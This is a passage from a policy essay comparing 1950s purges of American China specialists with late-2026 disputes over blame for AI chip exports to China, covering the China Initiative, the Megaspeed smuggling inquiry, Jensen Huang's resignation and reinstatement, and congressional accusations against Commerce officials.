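The Justice Department imposed much harsher penalties under the China Initiative, a programme it launched in 2018 to counter the theft of American technology. In *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, Yu (2024) puts the number of individual defendants at 148. They included university scientists whom prosecutors accused of hiding links to China, usually without charging them with spying.

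Several of these cases collapsed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of failing to disclose Chinese ties in his grant applications, but a court dismissed all the charges in January 2022. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to go on trial under the programme. His first trial ended in a mistrial and his second in an acquittal, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. An appeals court threw out the last conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2024, and in 2026 he was suing the university for firing him. Other prosecutions succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to the government about his work for a Chinese university.

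The Justice Department ended the programme on 23 February 2022, after a review by Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen, who said it was "not the right approach" (WFDD, 2022). Olsen admitted that grouping the cases together had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard of proof to people with ties to China (WorldECR, 2022).

A scientist could also lose research funding without being charged. The National Institutes of Health made allegations against nearly 250 scientists at about 100 institutions, and temporarily barred more than a fifth of them from applying for new grants. *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026) takes these figures from an investigation by the journal Science. As with the loyalty boards, an accusation could do lasting damage even if it never reached a court.

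Lawyers say this scrutiny has increased again. At a panel in June 2026, the former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher said the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", though most of the investigations had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement because it was less visible and more effective. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports both remarks. Congress had removed a plan to revive the original programme from a 2026 spending bill after 82 civil rights groups objected. Some recent charges have led to convictions. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April 2026 in a case about smuggled bacterial samples, and the government deported him.

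These defendants were mostly scientists, and their cases do not show that prosecutors chose them for their opinions on foreign policy. The cases matter to policy specialists because they also need contacts in China, and investigators may later treat those contacts as evidence, as happened to Service. A specialist who has seen colleagues questioned about old Chinese contacts may keep fewer contacts there, and will then know less about China.

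### Hawks who lost their jobs

Yet the best-documented removals of China officials in 2025 and 2026 were of people who wanted to be tougher on Beijing or whose job was to enforce restrictions on it. David Feith helped harden China policy at the State Department in Trump's first term, according to The Wire China's *David Feith on Trump 1.0 vs. Trump 2.0 and China* (2026). He returned in 2025 as the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and in April the Presidential Personnel Office fired him and several colleagues, Fortune (2025) reported.

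The firings followed an Oval Office visit by Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist who brought research on staff she considered neoconservative or insufficiently loyal to Trump. At least six people lost their jobs, according to CBS News' *Trump National Security Council staffers purged, U.S. officials say*. Trump denied that Loomer was responsible and said his administration would always let go of "people we don't like", people who could not do the job and people who "may have loyalties to someone else". One source told CBS that discussions about the staff had begun before Loomer's visit, and that the administration had been reprimanding people for meeting anyone it thought was not aligned with the president.

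Loomer also attacked Ivan Kanapathy, the council's senior director for Asia. She cited his ties to a firm that had also employed Leon Panetta and Michael Morell, both of whom held senior posts under President Obama, The Hill reported. Loomer used associations much as Kohlberg and McCarran's staff had, though she was looking for links to Trump's opponents rather than to Communists. In May the White House dismissed scores more of the council's staff and reassigned Alex Wong, the deputy national security adviser, whose loyalty Loomer had also questioned. Reader Supported News' *White House Dismisses Scores of National Security Council Staff* says some officials justified the wider cuts by calling the council bloated.

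The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also lost experienced people. The administration forced out Matthew Borman, a career official who had helped oversee restrictions on China, after decades in government. The department did not immediately explain why. Air Freight News described his removal as part of a wider effort to oust career officials, whom the administration often accused, without evidence, of undermining its agenda.

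Trump nominated Landon Heid, a China hawk, to run the export-control side of the bureau. The Senate Banking Committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 in May 2025, with every Democrat opposed. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised him for refusing to rule out lifting restrictions. Trump withdrew the nomination later that year. Karen Freifeld of Reuters wrote that the withdrawal raised questions about whether Trump was becoming more dovish toward Beijing.

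In January 2026 Elizabeth Cannon, who ran the Commerce office that can ban risky foreign technology from the American market, resigned, reportedly under pressure from senior officials. The department had recently put one of her deputies on leave. Her office had used that power only twice, against the Russian software company Kaspersky and against Chinese and Russian technology in cars, and had not issued its planned rules on Chinese drones and on trucks and buses. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick who had ordered the removals, and said the removals signalled that "truly standing up to China is not a priority" (the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Warren Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials*, 2026).

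The senators are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, and the removals alone do not prove the senators' explanation. Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, places the removals among broader cuts, including to the main cybersecurity agency, which also deals with threats unrelated to China. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, also describe a general loss of longtime officials at the export-control bureau and a slowdown in new rules.

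### Out of step with the president

Loyalty explains these cases better than softness or toughness toward China. Trump made Rubio, one of the Senate's best-known critics of Beijing, his secretary of state and, in 2025, his acting national security adviser, so a hawkish record did not disqualify someone he trusted. Feith's hawkish record did not protect him once people around the president doubted his loyalty. The evidence is weaker for Borman and Cannon because the administration gave no public reason that shows whether it acted over a dispute about China or out of its general distrust of career staff.

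To account for this, the earlier career model must also include the risk of angering the president. In that model, an official lost 5 points on average by recommending restraint and 1.5 by recommending firmness. If he also sees a one-in-ten chance that a hawkish recommendation will anger the president and immediately lose him 50 points, whether or not the policy fails, his average loss from firmness rises to 1.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.5 points, and restraint becomes the safer choice. Under a president who wanted confrontation, the extra risk would apply to restraint instead.

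Congress, by contrast, still pushes officials to be tough on China. Warren attacked Heid for possible leniency, and one of Cerny and Truex's interviewees said that being harsh on China was the only safe position for anyone running for office. An official who hopes to serve under several presidents therefore has to guess both what the next one will want and which statements a hostile committee might quote.

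The government also used less formal procedures to remove people in 2025 and 2026. Service had hearings before his dismissal and could cite departmental rules when he challenged it in court. The White House can dismiss political staff like Feith without a hearing or a finding of disloyalty, and Trump ended Heid's candidacy just by withdrawing his name. Officials who resign under pressure, as Cannon reportedly did, may leave no formal decision to challenge. People removed in these ways avoid the repeated investigations that Davies went through, but they also have no published finding that a court could one day overturn.

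## Who is already being blamed over China and AI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs his department's export-control bureau, still had their jobs in early December 2026, but members of both parties were accusing them, or the department, of letting China obtain advanced American chips. The accusers feared the United States would lose its lead in frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. They were assigning blame before China had overtaken the United States. Patrick Hurley similarly accused American diplomats in public in November 1945, about four years before the Nationalists fell.

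### Four accounts of who would be at fault

AI developers train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, rules that ban sales abroad or require a licence for them, to keep the most advanced chips from China. Some critics blame the people who sold chips to China anyway or failed to stop smugglers. At a hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of endangering national security for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively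 protecting loopholes for China to exploit."

Some of the sales were legal. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records in November 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

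Huang defended selling chips abroad in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He argued that the United States benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and can get more of them than anyone else. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has said it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. This may be right about the long run, but the chips would also help Chinese developers now. Mast compared selling them to selling China F-35 fighters, as Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*.

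Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, blames the controls themselves. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argued that they had made chips a matter of national pride in China, set off a wave of investment in Chinese chipmaking and cost American companies a huge market. He pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used clever software to manage with far fewer chips. But Chinese companies have kept trying to buy American chips. Senator Tom Cotton noted in a letter to Lutnick that smuggled chips were so common in China that a repair trade had grown up around them (Cotton, 2025). Beijing was also subsidising its chipmakers years before 2022, so the controls can at most have sped up an existing effort. Kumar saw signs that the most advanced models were bringing diminishing gains, but a year later the National Security Agency was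 urging organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI.

A third group blames regulation. In an essay opposing AI safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." In 2024 his firm paid for a website that opposed SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives both examples. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies."

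R1 showed that a Chinese developer was close behind, but not that American rules were the reason. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so it cannot have slowed anyone. Biden's order mostly asked the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Chinese developers face rules too, and since 2023 they have had to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Stricter American rules might still slow developers in future, but the rules so far give little support for that forecast.

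Others would blame Americans who let Chinese developers copy their models, or who use Chinese models themselves. A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In April 2025 the House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably done this with American models. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, sponsored a bipartisan bill that year to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Private companies were already using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's model Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

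Distillation is hard to stop altogether, because a copier can look like any other paying customer. The copier still needs chips and skilled engineers to train a model, though. A company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own servers without sending data to China, although the model could have hidden flaws. Huang told the senators that open models, which anyone can download, help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

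These accounts put opposite pressures on officials, who may later be accused of arming a rival if they approve a chip sale, or of driving the rival to build its own chips if they refuse. In the 1950s, by contrast, hardly anyone lost a career for being too hard on Mao.

### How companies spread the language of a race

All four accounts assume that the two countries are in a race that one will win. Americans began to talk this way in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and technology companies soon began using the idea in their appeals to government. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" to build AI as capable as people, and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told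 senators that restricting work on facial recognition would put America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration a list of policy requests that mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its arguments about data centres and copyright.

Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants tighter export controls so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia has called such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer, which collected these examples, accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it, but argues that they misread China, whose main AI strategy does not mention human-level AI and focuses on spreading existing tools through the economy. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build human-level AI, and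 China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it.

The idea of a race also affects how people hear calls for restraint. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials." Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at stopping Americans from building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it." Kelly was judging an argument partly by who else was making it, as Hurley had in 1945.

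### Megaspeed

The largest dispute over blame so far concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. Reuters reported in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of the chips to China.

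Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official who favours strict controls, describes several warning signs about Megaspeed in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In the autumn of 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner, replacing a holding company that belonged to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a large order from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Because Megaspeed was formally a Singapore company, its suppliers needed no licence.

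Cotton wrote to Lutnick in October 2025, days after The New York Times had investigated the company, and asked him to investigate it too. His letter described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes.

The government says it was already doing so. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. According to the statement, Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June.

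Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later testified that he had told the company to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, four months after that date (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Nvidia may have taken separate steps in June and October, but investigators will want to know what it shipped in between. McGuire adds that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. American companies could supply Aivres without a licence because the rules did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

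Nobody has publicly established how many of the chips reached China, or whether Nvidia knew any were going there. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

### Huang's resignation and return

On 8 October 2026 Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science. A month later Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), by then a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026). The relationship matters to the inquiry because Alice Huang's company was buying Nvidia's chips and she might have been able to learn about Nvidia's technology. He says he never gave her sensitive or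 confidential information, never thought she was a spy and never received a warning about her from the government.

No one has publicly proved that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said in mid-November that the Justice Department had not concluded that she was, Reuters reported in *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (2026). Beijing denies the allegation. Megaspeed said that she had left the company more than a year before, according to *Megaspeed* (Viviani, 2026). Desmond Shum, who spent two decades doing business in China, suspects in *Alice Huang* (2026) that she was mainly a commercial fixer for other people's business interests. He bases this on her earlier deals, which are also only circumstantial evidence.

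On 6 December CBS News reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had acted as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Faisal (2026), relaying the report in *DOJ Probes Ex-Megaspeed Executive Alice Huang Over Alleged Foreign-Agent Violations, CBS Reports*, says she has not been charged with any crime. Even a conviction would not necessarily mean she was a spy, because one of the laws in question also covers undeclared lobbying and publicity work.

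The government tightened its rules while Huang was out of office. On 16 November it began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rule stopped Chinese companies from renting large numbers of the chips they were not allowed to buy, which had been a legal way around the controls. It also restored Biden-era restrictions meant to keep Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made in Taiwanese and South Korean factories. McGuire says the government had not been fully enforcing these restrictions.

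Nvidia's chair had said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return. He also telephoned a board meeting to argue for it, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang the next day. They said that "senior levels of the United States government" had assured them he posed no security risk, but did not say who had given the assurance or on what evidence. Trump said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

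The president's favour protected Huang's job, but the congressional investigations continued, as McKenzie (2026) explained in *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*. Members of both parties criticised the board's decision.

### The December hearings

House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Teter for nine and a half hours the next day. Mast complained that Huang kept saying he did not know or could not remember. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who is due to take over Mast's committee in January, said Huang had told them Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter had said it was not really him. Meeks concluded that nobody at Nvidia was in charge of it. Mast said the company's controls were fit for "a video game chip-making company", and Moolenaar accused Teter of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage.

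Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, promised "facts, not a witch hunt" and said the senators would find out "who knew what and when they knew it." Warren said Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and to investors about his chip sales to China. Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the export rules, but he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee export controls.

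McGuire thought the hearings had exposed "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia but had not established how many chips had gone to China, which he considered the most important question. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many Nvidia chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire considered Huang's answers evasive.

### The accusations against Kessler

Mast blamed Kessler, a government official, more than Huang. He told Caputo and Curi that Kessler "did everything that he could" to help Nvidia evade export controls and had ignored reports of smuggling. "I think he's the one that's guilty in all of this," Mast said. He also accused Kessler of "outsourc[ing]" his oversight duties to Nvidia.

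The best evidence for the charge of outsourcing concerns the H200. According to the Republican majority's summary of Teter's interview, he said that around the beginning of 2026 Kessler had sent him the draft security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter showed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and the companies suggested changes. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented their position on a call with several American agencies.

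The House Foreign Affairs Committee published this under a heading that said Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. Teter's testimony, as summarised, shows that the companies commented on a draft, not that officials accepted any of their changes. Regulators often ask an industry whether a rule is workable, but it was poor judgment to let the seller speak for the buyers the conditions were supposed to restrain.

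The evidence that Kessler protected Megaspeed is weaker. In 2025 Teter learned that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on, so he spoke to Kessler, who sent him to the enforcement staff. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Lawmakers asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to intervene as a favour to Alice Huang. He said one "must consider the possibility", but added that he had not known about their relationship at the time.

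Caputo and Curi report that Teter had invoked Kessler's name, raising suspicions of undue interference. By Teter's account, however, Kessler only passed on his question, and the staff declined to answer it. Commerce also referred the case to the Justice Department, which it would be unlikely to have done if Kessler had suppressed it. Investigators may find that he did more, but nothing published by early December showed that he had broken the law or tried to stop the inquiry.

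The Commerce Department rejected Mast's accusations. It said that Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever before", and that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

The increase looks less impressive next to 2023, when the bureau imposed a $300 million penalty on a single company, the disk-drive maker Seagate, for sales to the Chinese firm Huawei. Export cases often take years, so some of the 2025 total probably came from investigations that began before Kessler took office that year. Penalty totals also cover only finished cases and don't measure how many chips the government has stopped.

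### The accusations against Lutnick's department

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made perhaps the most damaging complaint, because he served in the same cabinet as Lutnick. On 13 November he said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list, but that Commerce was in charge. The Associated Press story appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

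A listing could have made other suppliers seek a licence before shipping chips to Megaspeed, which Nvidia's "no sell" list could not do. The government sometimes avoids public steps that would alert the target of a criminal investigation, but Commerce did not give that explanation in its joint statement with the Justice Department three days later. It described its inspection and its cooperation with prosecutors, and praised "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick".

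Former employees gave a less flattering account in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, describing chaos, micromanagement and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. They may hold grudges, but their complaints are consistent with Bessent's. The bureau had also lost experienced officials such as Matthew Borman.

Members of both parties took up the issue. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that America could not keep its lead if his agency "fails to enforce its own controls", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, used milder terms when he asked Lutnick and Kessler for briefings, according to his committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.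 The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

A Republican senator has also demanded the letters that Commerce sent to Nvidia, as Gioino (2026) reported in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. The letters could do much to establish who was at fault. If the department clearly warned Nvidia about Megaspeed, Huang will find it harder to say the company did not know. If it gave no warning, Lutnick will have to explain why, because his own investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024.

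The China Hands Service and Davies reported and gave advice that their superiors could ignore. Kessler runs the bureau that issues the licences, so Congress has good reason to ask how he used that power. But allowing H200 sales was Trump's policy, and Mast, a Republican, called Kessler guilty and said that he had not had much to do with Lutnick. Hurley and McCarthy also started with junior officials rather than the presidents who set the policy.

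### Suspicion and real failures

The allegations about Alice Huang have also affected people with no connection to Nvidia. April Moh, a technology executive on the board of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans, said women in the industry had told her about odd looks from colleagues and questions about their laptops' security when they visited China. Someone had jokingly asked one of them if she was a spy. Rachel Lee, who runs the group, linked this to an old belief that Asians are permanent foreigners and disloyal. Both spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (2026).

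KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* found similar worries in California, where Huang had inspired some Asian Americans in technology. These are individual accounts, and nobody has measured how common such treatment is. But the failed prosecutions of scientists under the China Initiative give Asian Americans good reason to fear that suspicion could end innocent people's careers.

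Chinese state media went further in *US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy* (Deng, 2026), a Global Times article that quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who saw "McCarthyist logic" in treating anyone with connections to China as a possible spy. Another professor, Chen Hong, said lawmakers were using an unresolved personal matter to justify restrictions they already wanted. A foreign ministry spokesman called the spy allegation "purely unsubstantiated". The newspaper is not a neutral source on American civil liberties, because it speaks for a government that wants the chips and denies the espionage.

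Shen's criticism applies to some of what the accusers have said. Mast told Caputo and Curi that Alice Huang was "one of the smallest parts of all of this", and that Jensen Huang had many more problematic relationships with people connected to Chinese research laboratories. He mentioned Jensen Huang's friendship with the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, who also directs a laboratory that Mast says has worked with China's military. The head of a company that sold chips in China for years would naturally know such people. Knowing them does not prove disloyalty, any more than Service's lunches with Zhou Enlai did. Chen was also right that Congress was considering new chip restrictions before the scandal.

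But the case against Nvidia and the Commerce Department does not depend on whom Huang knew. Nvidia certified a cloud company that had no customers and little money. Teter testified that in 2025 he might not have seen a sign of smuggling in Nvidia's failure to locate as many as 50 of its advanced Blackwell chips. He also said that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in South-East Asia that it had stopped sales to companies linked to Alice Huang. The government left gaps in its rules that it was able to close within days of Huang's resignation. Huang has admitted that smugglers are taking Nvidia's chips into China, whereas McCarthy never produced a Communist in the State Department.

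## Whether blame over AI could lead to a purge

Lutnick or Kessler could lose his job over Nvidia's chips without starting a purge. If investigators find that Kessler mishandled export licences, dismissing him would be ordinary accountability. The removals of the 1950s did more damage because they reached officials whose job was to report and advise, and because those officials' colleagues took them as a warning. Most of the conditions that helped the accusers of that period exist again in some form.

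| Condition | 1949 to 1954 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A loss with a date | The Communists took the mainland within about a year | None so far, as American models still lead by some months |
| Identifiable officials | Diplomats who signed dispatches | Export-control officials and the negotiators with China, but also company heads |
| A paper trail | The White Paper, the Amerasia papers, the institute's files | Licence records, letters to Nvidia, public letters asking for talks |
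| A party with a motive | Republicans, who had not shared in China policy | Both parties, though each has allowed some chip sales |
| A way to remove people | Loyalty boards that could reopen old cases | Quick dismissals and forced resignations, often without a hearing |

### How far ahead American models are

China has not overtaken the United States in AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures cover only released models, so they may understate the American lead.

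Estimates of the lead have varied all year. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, said in June that the lead could be three, six or 18 months, depending on who was asked.

The difference in computing power is much larger. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites Epoch's finding that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10 per cent in China. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. So Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans with about a seventh of the computing power. This makes it hard to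 argue that approving or refusing one more shipment will decide who leads.

### A race without a finish line

Several people, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, argue that competition in AI has no single finish line. They dispute a common belief in Washington that the first country to build AI as capable as people will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage.

Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI will improve continuously, without crossing any one threshold that makes its owner all-powerful. He thinks competitors will copy each advance, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. Military advantage may depend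 less on having the newest model than on getting one into service. The American armed forces can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, so a three-month lead could disappear while officials are still testing the software.

Edelman agrees that nobody will get "some big memo" announcing that AI has matched human abilities. He and Graylin think that countries will gain more by using AI throughout their economies than by having the best model, and that China is concentrating on widespread use.

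The main objection is that AI may help its owner stay ahead. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, probably because the company was using its own AI for research. Croucher argues that automated researchers run on chips, so the country with the most chips could turn a short lead into a long one. If he is right, the race may have a decisive stage after all, but it would take place largely inside companies, and outsiders might recognise it only years later.

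Graylin wants the United States to narrow its export controls, and he says less about the possibility of a self-reinforcing lead. His argument is stronger about blame. In 1949 anyone could see on a map that Chiang had lost China, whereas a country can fall behind in chatbots while leading in robots, and soon catch up. Without an agreed finish line, accusers will find it harder to show that anything has been lost for good.

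### Events that could serve as the date

Even without a real finish line in AI, accusers could seize on an event that looked enough like one. The most obvious candidate is a Chinese model at the top of the main rankings. People were quick to look for culprits after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. David Sacks used it to criticise Biden's rules, although the model had not taken the lead. American developers stayed ahead, and people moved on to other arguments. A month-long Chinese lead would probably have a similar effect, but a two-year lead would be much more dangerous for the officials who had approved chip sales.

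A major theft might do more harm to individuals, because investigators would have a crime to solve and a list of people who had access. Congress has already been making the case that China is stealing American AI. In spring 2026 the House select committee on China held a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", according to the Washington Examiner column *The US-China AI war heats up*. If spies copied the weights of a leading model, the file of numbers that makes it work, the discovery would resemble the Soviet atomic test of 1949 more than the fall of China. Suspicion would probably fall first on company employees, especially those born in China, and only later on officials accused of lax security.

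A large cyberattack carried out with a Chinese model could also give people a specific date to point to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. These scenarios are guesses about how people would react, and an event that seemed decisive to engineers might hardly interest voters.

### Accusers in both parties

Unlike the Republicans after 1949, neither party today can attack the other over China without exposing its own record. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said at a news conference, "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Biden let critical technology flow overseas. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports both statements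 and notes that the Biden administration also allowed Nvidia to sell some chips in China.

The parties agree more about the remedy. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to make exporters track the location of advanced chips. Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored a similar bill in the Senate, and Republican leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, although an industry group that includes Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against it. In November two senior House Republicans warned Trump that China's growing dominance in AI threatened American economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. So an official accused of helping China could not count on either party to defend him, much as the China Hands could not after McCarran joined their accusers.

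In January 2027 the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They will be able to issue subpoenas and publish what they find, and they have a reason to show that a Republican administration armed China, but they cannot dismiss anyone in the executive branch. Truman's and Eisenhower's departments dismissed their own officials partly to satisfy Congress. Trump has so far resisted such pressure, and he demanded Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia while both parties were investigating the company.

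The greater danger to officials may come with the next president, in January 2029. This is an inference from the 1950s, when Dulles reopened cases that his predecessors had closed. Trump's appointees would have left by then. The people still in office would be career staff who drafted the licences or took notes at the talks, and an administration that wanted to blame them would have the files. It would not have a loyalty board, but recent removals suggest that it might be able to remove them without one.

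### The Trump–Xi talks

If officials fear appearing soft on China, they should be most afraid of negotiating AI limits with China. Diplomacy in 2026 allows a partial test of this.

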